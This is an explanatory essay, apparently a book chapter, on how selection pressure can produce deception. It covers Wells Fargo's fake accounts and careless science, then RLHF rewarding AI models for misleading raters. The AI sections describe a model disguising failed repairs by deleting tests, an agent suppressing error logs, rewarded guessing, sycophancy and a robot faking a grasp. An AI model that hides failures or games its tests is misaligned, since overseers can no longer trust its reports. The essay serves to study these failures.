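The Wells Fargo case is unusually well documented. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) sets out the regulator's findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents an investigation by four of the bank's directors and a law firm. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) criticises that report as only nominally independent, and the report's account of the board's own conduct does need caution. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank accepted a detailed statement of facts as true and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

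The bank's strategy was to sell more products to existing customers. Its Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly reports ranked managers by sales, down to the district level. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

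Worthless accounts made later targets harder to meet honestly, because the bank counted them when it set the next year's goals. Suppose that 20 of a branch's 100 sales last year were worthless and its new target is 105. To meet it without worthless sales, the branch has to raise its real sales from 80 to 105, an increase of 31%, even though the target is only 5% above last year's total.

Staff opened accounts and ordered cards in customers' names without their permission, sometimes forging their signatures. The bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling about $2 million.

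One remedy for neglected tasks is to measure more of them, and the bank tried this. It gave credit for some new accounts only if they contained money, so employees moved money into them from the customer's other accounts or deposited their own money. The bank also surveyed customers about service, and some employees entered false phone numbers so that it could not reach people who might complain. In one case, a branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' numbers.

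### Did higher targets cause more cheating?

The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as targets became harder to meet, then passed 95% by 2016 after the bank eased them. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the rate per employee nearly tripled. Allegations then fell to 958 in early 2016. These changes are consistent with pressure causing the cheating, but the bank also tightened its monitoring after 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices.

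January provides a better comparison because the bank raised daily targets that month every year, in a campaign called Jump into January. From 2008 onwards, the share of new accounts with money in them was always lower in January than in an average month, although largely the same people must have been selling the same products in the months on either side. Customers may be short of money after Christmas, which could explain some of the difference, but regional managers also complained that the campaign produced poor accounts.

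The directors' lawyers read the records of 1,341 investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation. Most of the dismissed employees had admitted misconduct. They often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses, though cheating out of fear is more flattering to admit than cheating for money. The sample was also unrepresentative, because the lawyers had chosen a disproportionate number of managers' cases. The head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said employees had wanted both to meet targets and to earn bonuses.

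### What senior managers knew

In 2002 the bank discovered that almost an entire branch in Colorado had manipulated its figures during a sales promotion. Two years later an internal investigator reported that cases of "gaming", the bank's term for such manipulation, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator wrote that employees feared losing their jobs and felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and recommended reducing or abolishing the goals.

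Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that the report reached anyone beyond the auditors, lawyers and other staff who first received it. But in its agreement with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that senior leaders of the Community Bank had learned through several channels, from 2002 onwards, that cheating was increasing and that sales goals and pressure were causing it. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, told John Stumpf, later the chief executive, in a 2004 email that a bank was "asking for trouble" if it rewarded daily sales alone.

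By 2012 regional managers were regularly telling Tolstedt that the goals were too high. The directors' report says that when one of them spoke to the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for the investigation. In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's employees each year for sales misconduct. He took this as good news because he thought it meant that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly, but that 99% included any employees whose misconduct the bank had not caught.

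The directors say management first told the board in February 2014 that sales practices were a noteworthy risk. They say the board learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for these practices since 2011. The bank abolished its product sales goals in October 2016.

### Did the bank select dishonest staff?

Selection could have increased cheating even if no employee changed their behaviour. Suppose one banker in ten always invents sales when short of a target, and the others never do. Each year 10% of the dishonest bankers and 40% of the honest ones miss their targets and leave, and one in ten of their replacements is dishonest. The dishonest share rises from 10% to about 13% in the first year and eventually levels off at about 31%, because the replacements come from outside. Young moths, by contrast, inherit their colour from the moths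 that survived. If the successful bankers trained the newcomers, dishonesty could spread further.

Some of these conditions existed at Wells Fargo. Between 2011 and 2015 the Community Bank's annual staff turnover was at least 30%, and it reached 41% in 2012. Witnesses told the investigators that promotion often depended on sales, so people with little experience became managers if they sold well. Practices also spread as staff moved. One branch manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that a debit card "came with" an account. The head of the Arizona region had taken it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. Tolstedt held her up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Arizona was also one of the worst areas for suspicious accounts.

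But nobody has shown that honest staff were more likely to leave. Witnesses said that the bank sometimes dismissed people for missing sales goals, but the investigators could not establish how many. Much of the turnover would probably have happened anyway, since 33% of the bank's tellers left in one year, compared with 28% at other financial companies. The bank also selected against cheating by dismissing those it caught. Almost all of them worked in branches, so the dismissals did much less to remove the managers who had applied the pressure. Researchers could settle the question with personnel records that showed whether people who left had opened fewer suspicious accounts than similar colleagues who stayed.

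Selection by sales figures is also less automatic than in the example, because managers have targets of their own. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) examined pay data from 244 firms and found that sales managers close to a quota had a personal reason to keep weak sellers and lower those sellers' targets. Benson estimates that this explains 13–15% of such decisions.

Unlike moths, people can foresee selection. A banker who expects to lose their job for missing a target may start inventing sales before the bank has dismissed anyone. The threat of selection then works as an incentive, and the cheating is deliberate. The 2004 report on gaming described this fear, so it is evidence that staff were under pressure, but not that turnover had made the bank's workforce less honest.

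### What the staff knew

An employee who forges a signature or moves a customer's money to make an account look active knows that the record is false, so the false accounts were intentional deception. The case is strong evidence that pressure to meet a target can lead people to falsify records. It gives only limited support to the claim that selection produces deception without intent, because selection may at most have helped to spread practices that employees knew were wrong.

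Accounts that customers agreed to but never used are a less clear case than the forged ones, and they did more to inflate the bank's published average of about six products per household. Removing every suspicious account and every account that never held money would have lowered that average by at most 0.04 in any quarter, whereas executives recognised that up to a tenth of the products counted in it had gone unused for a year. The bank admitted that employees had often sold such products knowing that customers did not want them.

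Other unused accounts may have been honest mistakes. One manager compared them to bread makers, which people buy and mean to use but never do, and wrote that it would be hard to tell such accounts from products the bank should never have sold. A banker who believed that every customer needed a second account would probably have sold more than a colleague with doubts, and so had a better chance of promotion. Selection could have favoured that mistaken belief without anyone intending to mislead customers, but investigators did not record what successful bankers believed.

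## Can an institution mislead people when none of its members means to?

At Wells Fargo, it was hard to separate selection from the pressure on staff to cheat. The two are easier to separate in science, at least in theory, because researchers have modelled laboratories that compete for jobs and in which nobody cheats. Smaldino and McElreath argue that careless methods can spread simply because they produce more publications (*The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, 2016).

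Their argument depends on the same three conditions as the evolution of moths. Laboratories use different methods, some methods lead to more publications and so to more jobs, and students tend to keep the methods they learned.

Sincere researchers can easily produce false findings. Suppose a team tests a useless treatment and measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that reports only the significant results may believe it has made a discovery, and its students may learn that good researchers measure many things. Researchers once used methods that were standard in their field and detected apparent brain responses to emotional stimuli in a dead salmon.

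### A hundred competing laboratories

In the model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. A laboratory's power, *W*, is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis. Its effort, *e*, runs from 1 to 100 and measures how rigorous its work is. Rigour takes time, so the chance of starting a study in any time step is

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

The chance of mistaking a false hypothesis for a true one is

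α = *W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]

Journals publish every positive result but no negative ones, except for replications. If power is 0.8 and nobody replicates anything, the formulas imply these averages for one laboratory over 100 time steps:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
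| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

After each time step, the oldest of ten randomly picked laboratories closes. Another ten are picked at random, and the one with the most credit, mainly from publications, founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory copies its founder's traits, with occasional small random changes.

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their model 50 times for a million time steps. When only power could evolve, laboratories came to declare every hypothesis true. No real field would tolerate that, so they then held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose, although no laboratory cheated or changed its methods in response to incentives.

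Replicating published findings did not prevent the decline. In one version, a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that finding had earned. Replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell, only more slowly.

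A simpler version of the model, without evolution, showed why. Frequent replication could make careful laboratories do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection and had the highest scores. Founders of new laboratories come from the top of each sample, so those lucky few had the most influence on the next generation. The result therefore depends on how heavily a field rewards its top scorers, and replication might work better where other good laboratories also train many successors.

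### Has this happened in real science?

Competition for scientific jobs has increased. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

Smaldino and McElreath's main evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. (In their model, "power" covers a laboratory's whole procedure, including any further analyses it tries, so it can be high when statistical power is low.) Low statistical power makes published findings less reliable. If ten of 100 hypotheses are true and 5% of the false ones test positive by chance, 36% of positive results are false when statistical power is 0.8, and 65% are false when it is 0.24.

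The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of improving.

This is good evidence that a well-known fault persisted, but not that selection caused it. Small studies are cheap, and some researchers may run them knowingly because they need publications. Smaldino and McElreath think both explanations are probably partly true, but say there isn't enough evidence to settle the question. They also point out that common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. Selection would produce this pattern, but so could wishful thinking. A better test would be whether laboratories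 with less rigorous methods place more of their students in research jobs.

### When careful laboratories win

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one important assumption. In the earlier model, laboratories pick hypotheses blindly. Stewart and Plotkin let effort improve the choice, because a laboratory that works on theory can discard unlikely ideas before testing them. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

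P(true) = [*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)] / *e*

where *b*₀ is the chance at minimum effort and *b*₁ is the limit it approaches as effort grows. If these are 1% and 25%, raising effort from 1 to 2 increases the chance from 1% to 13%.

In their simulations, careless science outcompeted careful science whether every hypothesis had a 1% or a 25% chance of being true. But when laboratories had to work to raise that chance from 1% towards 25%, effort rose and false positives became rare. If a laboratory cut corners slightly, it chose worse hypotheses but still tested them strictly enough to reject most of the false ones, so it had less to publish.

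Careless science was also stable. Where every laboratory calls every hypothesis true, a slightly more careful one publishes less, so whether a field ends up careful or careless depends on where it starts. Replication alone could not make a careless field careful, but in some cases a field needed replication as well as theory. Replication also had to be a fixed policy, because it declined when laboratories' replication rates could evolve.

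Smaldino and McElreath wrote that existing incentives, if nothing changes, will "necessarily" degrade scientific practice. Stewart and Plotkin's model is a counterexample, but it depends on treating effort as a single trait, so that a laboratory that chooses hypotheses carefully must also test them strictly. If laboratories could choose carefully but test laxly, they would get at least as many positive results in less time, and in the absence of replication, selection would favour lax testing.

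Real careers also depend on more than the number of publications. Smaldino and McElreath accept that plenty of good science still gets done, partly because many committees try to judge the quality of a researcher's work.

### Remedies that spread without working

Honest testimony can give a useless remedy a good reputation. Suppose 100 people take it and 30 recover, as they would have without it. If half of those who recover tell their friends, but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 15 stories of success and 7 of failure. A listener who heard all these true stories would conclude that the remedy works for about two people in three.

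De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, looked for this bias in Amazon reviews of a book on the Atkins diet. Of the 69 reviewers who reported their weight after about six months, 93% had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of the 71 participants in a clinical trial of the diet. The gap was similar in each of ten periods between 1996 and 2012, which is evidence against fake reviews as the cause, since those should cluster around particular dates, such as the release of a new edition. Some reviewers may have exaggerated, or had more weight to lose than the women in the trial, so the gap may not be entirely due to disappointed dieters not posting reviews.

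De Barra and colleagues also asked people to choose between two diets, each shown with three reviews. People were more inclined to choose a diet with typical Amazon reviews than one whose reviews matched the trial results. Patients may mislead themselves in the same way. The survey in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* found that people strongly favoured continuing a treatment after some improvement, even though the treatment might not have caused it.

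Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, show that useless remedies could spread even without biased reports. In their model, sick people copy remedies they see others using, without judging how well they work. If one person a month copies each sick user, a remedy that cures people in a month gains one new user per patient, while a useless one that people use for two months, before they recover or give up, gains two.

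If people gave up the useless remedy after two weeks, it would gain only half a convert per user and die out. Effective remedies also spread more when people keep using them after recovery, or when the illness returns and others can see satisfied users take them again. But if people are very persistent, a remedy that delays recovery can spread best. These results come from a model, and Tanaka and colleagues did not test them against records of real remedies.

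### Firms that survive

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to firms. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An observer farther along would find travellers only on that road, though none had chosen it for its petrol. Alchian argued that profitable firms likewise survive in a market whether their owners planned well, copied others or were lucky.

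Alchian wanted to explain how economists could predict business behaviour without knowing anyone's motives, and was not writing about deception. But his argument implies that a seller who sincerely believes in a useless remedy could outlast a more doubtful rival, if confidence attracts customers. This is more likely with a cold cure than with nails, because customers soon notice a bad nail, while a cold goes away even if the cure does nothing.

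### A general rule and its exceptions

John and colleagues treat cases like these as examples of a single process, which they call proxy failure. They expect a proxy to come under pressure to diverge from the goal when it affects how those it measures are rewarded or selected and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Nobody has to look for these less useful ways, since random variation will eventually produce some of them and selection will keep them.

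One of their examples is addiction. The brain uses dopamine signals to estimate what is worth doing, and some drugs raise dopamine directly. The brain then gives drug-seeking more weight, though no part of the brain is trying to cheat.

Pressure does not always lead to failure. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and have to change, but many public institutions face no such check. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that nothing can raise the proxy without also advancing the goal. John and colleagues suggest that failure is more likely in complex systems, where there are more ways to raise a proxy, but say nobody has rigorously tested this.

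One of several objections in commentaries published with the article was that people constantly rely on rules of thumb, which are also proxies, without this kind of failure. A doctor can use fever as a sign of infection for years without making fevers less informative. This fits the theory's first condition, since fevers do not become more common because doctors look for them, but it shows that using an imperfect proxy is not enough to cause the failure.

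The biologist Peter Nonacs disputed two of John and colleagues' biological examples. They had suggested that peahens may choose males with large tails even when the tails no longer indicate good health. Nonacs replied that a peahen's evolutionary success depends on having more grandchildren than other peahens, and large tails may be an excellent guide to that if they make her sons attractive. The other example was newborn marsupials, which race to reach their mother's limited number of teats and have unusually strong forearms. Nonacs denied that this was a failure either, and proposed warning colours as a better example. Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal, which biologists have to infer in nature.

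Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, objected that many proxies are poor from the start. Academic publishers make profits of 20–40%, partly because researchers write and review articles for them without payment. Profit would therefore be a poor measure of the publishers' performance even if nobody had tried to raise it. So a gap between a proxy and its goal is not evidence that selection caused the gap.

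A proxy can also diverge from a goal without making things worse overall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy does harm. To adapt Neth's example, which uses happiness and beauty, suppose the value of a department's research is *x* + *y*, where *x* stands for the number of papers and *y* for their reliability, and limited time keeps 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. If the department starts with *x* and *y* both at 3 and then maximises *x* alone, *x* rises to about 4.25 and *y* falls to 0, so the value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with both at 2, maximising *x* raises the value from 4 to about 4.25.

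In this kind of model, maximising the proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth shows that this leaves things worse than at the start if some omitted feature matters so much that no gain in other features could make up for reducing it to its minimum. If the best possible outcome merely includes more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature, maximising the proxy falls short of that outcome but may still improve on the start.

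Neth's results describe only the long run, and maximising a proxy may help for a while. The results also assume that the features a proxy omits use up resources without raising the proxy. This assumption fails for Stewart and Plotkin's laboratories, where effort improves hypotheses and so can increase publications.

### Deception or error?

A proxy can fail without deceiving anyone. If a committee rewards the number of papers and gets many trivial ones, its count is still accurate. Careless science counts as functional deception only if careless methods persist because people treat false findings as true.

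In Smaldino and McElreath's model, low-effort laboratories publish more than careful ones mostly because their false findings pass as true. A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes 19.9 papers per 100 time steps, while one with an effort of 75 publishes 7.8. If journals could recognise and reject false findings, the low-effort laboratory would still publish slightly more, 6.1 papers compared with 5.0, because it works faster. An occasional false finding from a careful laboratory is an error, like a capuchin's mistaken alarm call, because the laboratory's methods did not spread by producing such findings.

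This assumes that journals and employers reward positive results because they believe the results are discoveries. If employers counted papers without caring whether they were true, careless methods could spread without misleading those employers. Readers may also have learned to be sceptical, since many prominent researchers believe that as much as half of the scientific literature may be wrong. But readers can't tell which findings are false just by doubting the literature in general. Scholars still unknowingly cite discredited studies, and by one estimate researchers have tried to replicate less than 1% of psychological research.

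The remedies are less clear cases of deception. A friend who reports a recovery gains nothing from the listener's mistake, but a seller does, even a sincere one. Biased testimony is therefore functional deception if it keeps a useless remedy on sale. Tanaka and colleagues' model describes something closer to error, because the remedy spreads when its users stay ill and visible for longer, and nobody has to overestimate how well it works.

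In real science, the answer may differ between practices. Small studies may have become common mainly because they are cheap, in which case the false findings are a by-product. Measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one takes more work, so its spread is harder to explain unless the findings it produces are mistaken for discoveries.

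## How can human feedback reward an AI model for misleading people?

Careless laboratories can publish more than careful ones because journals often can't tell false findings from true ones. People who rate an AI model's work can have the same difficulty. Suppose a developer is training a model to repair faulty programs, and the model cannot repair one of them. It can report the failure or produce something that only looks like a repair, perhaps by deleting the test that exposed the fault.

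Let a real repair earn a reward of 1 and an admitted failure earn *r*, which is less than 1. A disguised failure also earns 1 if it passes, but it costs *k* if the rater catches it, which happens with probability *d*. The average reward for disguise is

(1 − *d*) − *dk* = 1 − *d*(1 + *k*)

Disguise therefore earns more than admission when

*d* < (1 − *r*) / (1 + *k*)

If an admitted failure earns 0.2 and there is no penalty for disguise, disguising a failure earns more on average than admitting it unless raters catch more than 80% of disguised failures. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 40%. Raising the reward for admission to 0.6 instead would have the same effect, but the model would then gain less by succeeding rather than admitting failure. If raters never catch a disguised failure, no penalty makes a difference.

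This calculation does not include the model's intentions. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about RLHF in general. Most discussion of deception has been about scheming, in which a model deceives people now to serve its later goals. Larsen argues that RLHF also selects deceptive actions directly, because they earn more reward. In his view, once a model can produce strategies that deceive people, those strategies will prevail, even if the model has no explicit representation of the person it is deceiving.

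The calculation supports Larsen only where raters catch few enough disguised failures. Above the threshold, the same training would favour admission.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Disguised failures are harder to catch when human raters can't see much of a model's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards under these conditions. In its main example, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computing. The human rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace there.

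Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the human, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5, and a hidden failure costs 5 + *h*, because the human would rather know about it. When the log shows that the drivers are in place and nothing more, the human thinks there is a probability *s* that the agent tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Otherwise, the human assumes, it stopped after the drivers. The human therefore values a silent log at

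*s*(1 − 5 − *h*) + (1 − *s*) = 1 − *s*(5 + *h*)

A log that shows the failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure earns more than showing it as long as *s*, the human's estimate of the probability that a log showing no failure is hiding one, is below 5/(5 + *h*). If *h* is 1, honest logging earns more only when that estimate is above 83%.

Suppose *h* is 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the human thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely. An attempt with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the human values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so standard RLHF favours suppression.

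Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They compare the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the policy that is best for the human. The agent's policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the human and, on average, makes the human overestimate its results by more. This fits the working definition of functional deception, since training favours suppression only because the human overrates hidden failures.

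A more sceptical rater can solve the problem. If the rater is more than 83% sure that silence in the log conceals a failure, and CUDA is likely enough to install, RLHF favours the best policy, which is to attempt the installation with normal logging. But scepticism can also do harm. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the rater is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure, the agent should install the drivers and stop. That is worth 1, but the rater would value the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because a normal log shows the rater that no failure was hidden.

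Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Compared with the best policy, the human underestimates the agent's results by less, but the results are worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Overjustification is wasteful but doesn't deceive anyone, so a rater's incomplete information doesn't have to lead to deception.

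In another example, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy looks the same as no attempt. The agent can prove that it succeeded by producing a long log, but the human would rather not read one. In this example, half of attempts succeed and a long log lowers the human's reward by 1. If the human thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed, RLHF favours skipping NumPy. Below 30%, RLHF favours the long log. It never favours the best policy, which is to install NumPy with normal logging, because skipping NumPy always looks better to the human.

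Lang and colleagues prove that one problem or the other must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the best. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the average amount by which the human overestimates it, minus the average amount by which the human underestimates it. So if a worse policy looks better than the best one, the human must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less.

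Raters might learn to recognize a deceptive policy. If the agent always tries to install CUDA and suppresses errors, a silent log always means failure. A human who knew this would set *s* to 1, and suppressing errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the policy's apparent value would equal its true value. But a reward model trained on earlier ratings will not adapt unless developers collect new ratings.

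Another possible remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the rater could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated human. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the tests, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The corrected version failed when CUDA had an even chance of installing. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the training procedure can't learn from ratings which of the two the human would prefer.

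### Rewards for guessing

A test can encourage a model to make things up even when an answer key makes mistakes easy to catch. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In terms of the threshold formula, *r* and *k* are both zero, so guessing raises the expected score unless the guess is certain to be wrong. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

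This matters even if test scores are never used as a training reward, because developers use them to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

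Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) marks, a guess raises the expected score only when its probability of being right is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 3 marks, for example, the model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Giving 0.75 of a mark for "I don't know", with no penalty for errors, sets the same threshold.

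The later paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but lost marks under ordinary scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing a mark for each error, the safeguard improved every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. So a developer who looked only at ordinary scores would have rejected a method that made the models more reliable.

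Whether rewarded guessing is deception depends on who marks the answers. A marker with an answer key isn't fooled by a wrong guess and gives it no credit. The model learns to guess because correct guesses are rewarded, and false answers are a by-product. A user may believe a false answer, but that is not why the model learned to guess.

A model that makes a lucky guess gets credit for knowledge it doesn't have, like the Chicago pupils who marked C for every remaining question. If developers choose a model because they mistake its luck for knowledge, guessing persists as functional deception. The same is true when a human rater has no answer key and prefers a confident falsehood to "I don't know" because it sounds right. Kalai and colleagues note that the language models used to mark some tests may also accept a wrong answer.

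Many false answers begin as simple errors, because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely in a model's initial training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Later training, including RLHF, has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so human feedback can make a model more truthful where raters know the truth.

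### A game between models

These calculations show which behaviour earns the most, but not how a population would come to adopt it. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) addresses this with a game in which two populations of models compete for a judge's approval. Each model's answer is either aligned, meaning it fits the request and human values, or misaligned. Each type of answer becomes more or less common according to the replicator equation, without the models reasoning about what to do.

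The judge normally prefers an aligned answer to a misaligned one, but makes a mistake with probability ε. The first number in each cell is the first model's chance of winning, and the second is its rival's:

| | Rival aligned | Rival misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **First model aligned** | *a*, *b* | 1 − ε, ε |
| **First model misaligned** | ε, 1 − ε | *c*, *d* |

Here *d* is a chance of winning, not of detection. A fair judge choosing between two answers of the same type picks each about half the time. If ε is 0.1, an aligned answer wins 50% of the time against an aligned rival, while a misaligned answer wins 10%. Against a misaligned rival, an aligned answer wins 90% of the time and a misaligned one wins 50%. Aligned answers win more often against either type of rival, so alignment spreads through both populations.

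Mattsson finds five rest points, where the shares of aligned and misaligned answers stop changing. In four of them, each population contains only one type of answer, and in the fifth both populations are mixed. With a fair judge, the only stable rest point is the one where every answer is aligned. Mattsson concludes that if the judge is strongly biased towards one population, the other becomes misaligned while the favoured one stays aligned.

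This is correct for some kinds of bias. Suppose the judge chooses the first model only 5% of the time when both answers are aligned, but is fair when both are misaligned. If its rival is aligned, the first model does better by giving a misaligned answer, which the judge mistakenly chooses 10% of the time. The rival still does best by staying aligned.

Under Mattsson's condition, however, the judge has the same strong bias when both answers are misaligned, and the result fails. Against a misaligned rival, the favoured model would win 90% of the time with an aligned answer but 95% with a misaligned one, so it would not stay aligned. With these payoffs, the two populations would cycle instead of settling.

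The game shows that a judge's bias can favour misaligned answers even when no model reasons about the judge. But it doesn't represent deception, because a misaligned answer doesn't have to mislead anyone. The first model gains from misalignment only because the judge treats its aligned answers so unfairly.

### From reward to behaviour

How much a misleading answer spreads also depends on how often the model produced it before training and how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

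new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of optimisation. Eicher's simulated models reproduced by a rule of the same form. How far the steps of real training resemble selection is a separate question.

Suppose a model disguises 10% of its failures and admits the rest. Raters catch 30% of disguised failures and impose no penalty when they do, so disguise earns an average of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for admission. If the reward model gives each type of answer its average reward and β is 5, training multiplies the odds of disguise by e^2.5, or about 12, which raises the share of failures the model disguises from 10% to about 58%. If the original model never disguised a failure, the formula would leave the share at zero, regardless of the reward for disguise.

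Shapira and colleagues apply this formula to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training increases sycophancy when agreement correlates with higher reward among the original model's answers. For strong optimisation, the relevant quantity is e^(β × reward), so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can decide the result. They then used publicly available reward models to score answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. Answers that corrected the mistake earned more on average for most questions, but answers that agreed with the user earned more for roughly 30–40% of them.

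Raters can usually prefer agreement without making it pay. Suppose they prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. Reward models usually measure preferences by log-odds, so the agreeing answer's average advantage is

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

The negative result means that corrections earn more on average, so gentle training would reduce agreement.

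All these results rest on simplified assumptions about raters. The threshold calculation assumes that raters catch every kind of disguise equally often, but a model could learn to favour the kinds they miss. Lang and colleagues assume that raters work out the average value of everything that might have happened in each log, and that they choose the log with the higher average more reliably when the gap is larger. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this, but expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

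The results also come from simplified models of training. Lang's and Shapira's groups assume unlimited ratings and a procedure that finds the best policy for the learned reward. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing maximises a test score, but not that a particular model will learn to guess. In practice, training may stop well before it reaches the behaviour with the highest reward. It may also favour misleading answers that no human rater preferred, because a reward model that has seen too few ratings can score them too highly.

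## Have trained AI models learned to mislead in this way?

In one of the earliest cases, researchers at OpenAI were training programs by asking people which of two behaviours was better, an early form of RLHF. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

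The fix suggests that people's approval had sustained the trick, because the trick stopped working once they could see better. A program that controls a hand and learns only from people's choices is also unlikely to have intended to deceive anyone, though nobody tested that. This single anecdote can't show how often such training goes wrong.

Language models are harder to interpret because they learned from human writing, which contains plenty of lies and sales talk. A misleading answer may therefore come from imitation, from a plan or from reward. An experiment has to show that misleading answers became more common because they earned more reward to establish that selection is responsible, and it also has to rule out that the model reasoned about the people it misled to establish that no intent was involved. Researchers have fairly good evidence about the effect of reward, but hardly any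 that rules out reasoning.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test the effect of rewarding a model. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could check the model's choices against an answer key and each program against an average of 34 tests.

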